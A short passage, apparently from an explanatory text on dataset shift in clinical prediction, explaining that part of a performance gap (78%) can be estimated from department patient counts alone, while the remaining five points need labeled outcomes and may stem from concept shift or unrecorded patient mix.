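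The 78% can be calculated before any outcomes at the target are known, because it requires only a count of patients by department. The other five points can be measured only with labeled cases. They may come from a change in the relation between features and outcome, or from a difference in patient mix that the departments do not capture, such as sicker patients on the target's wards.
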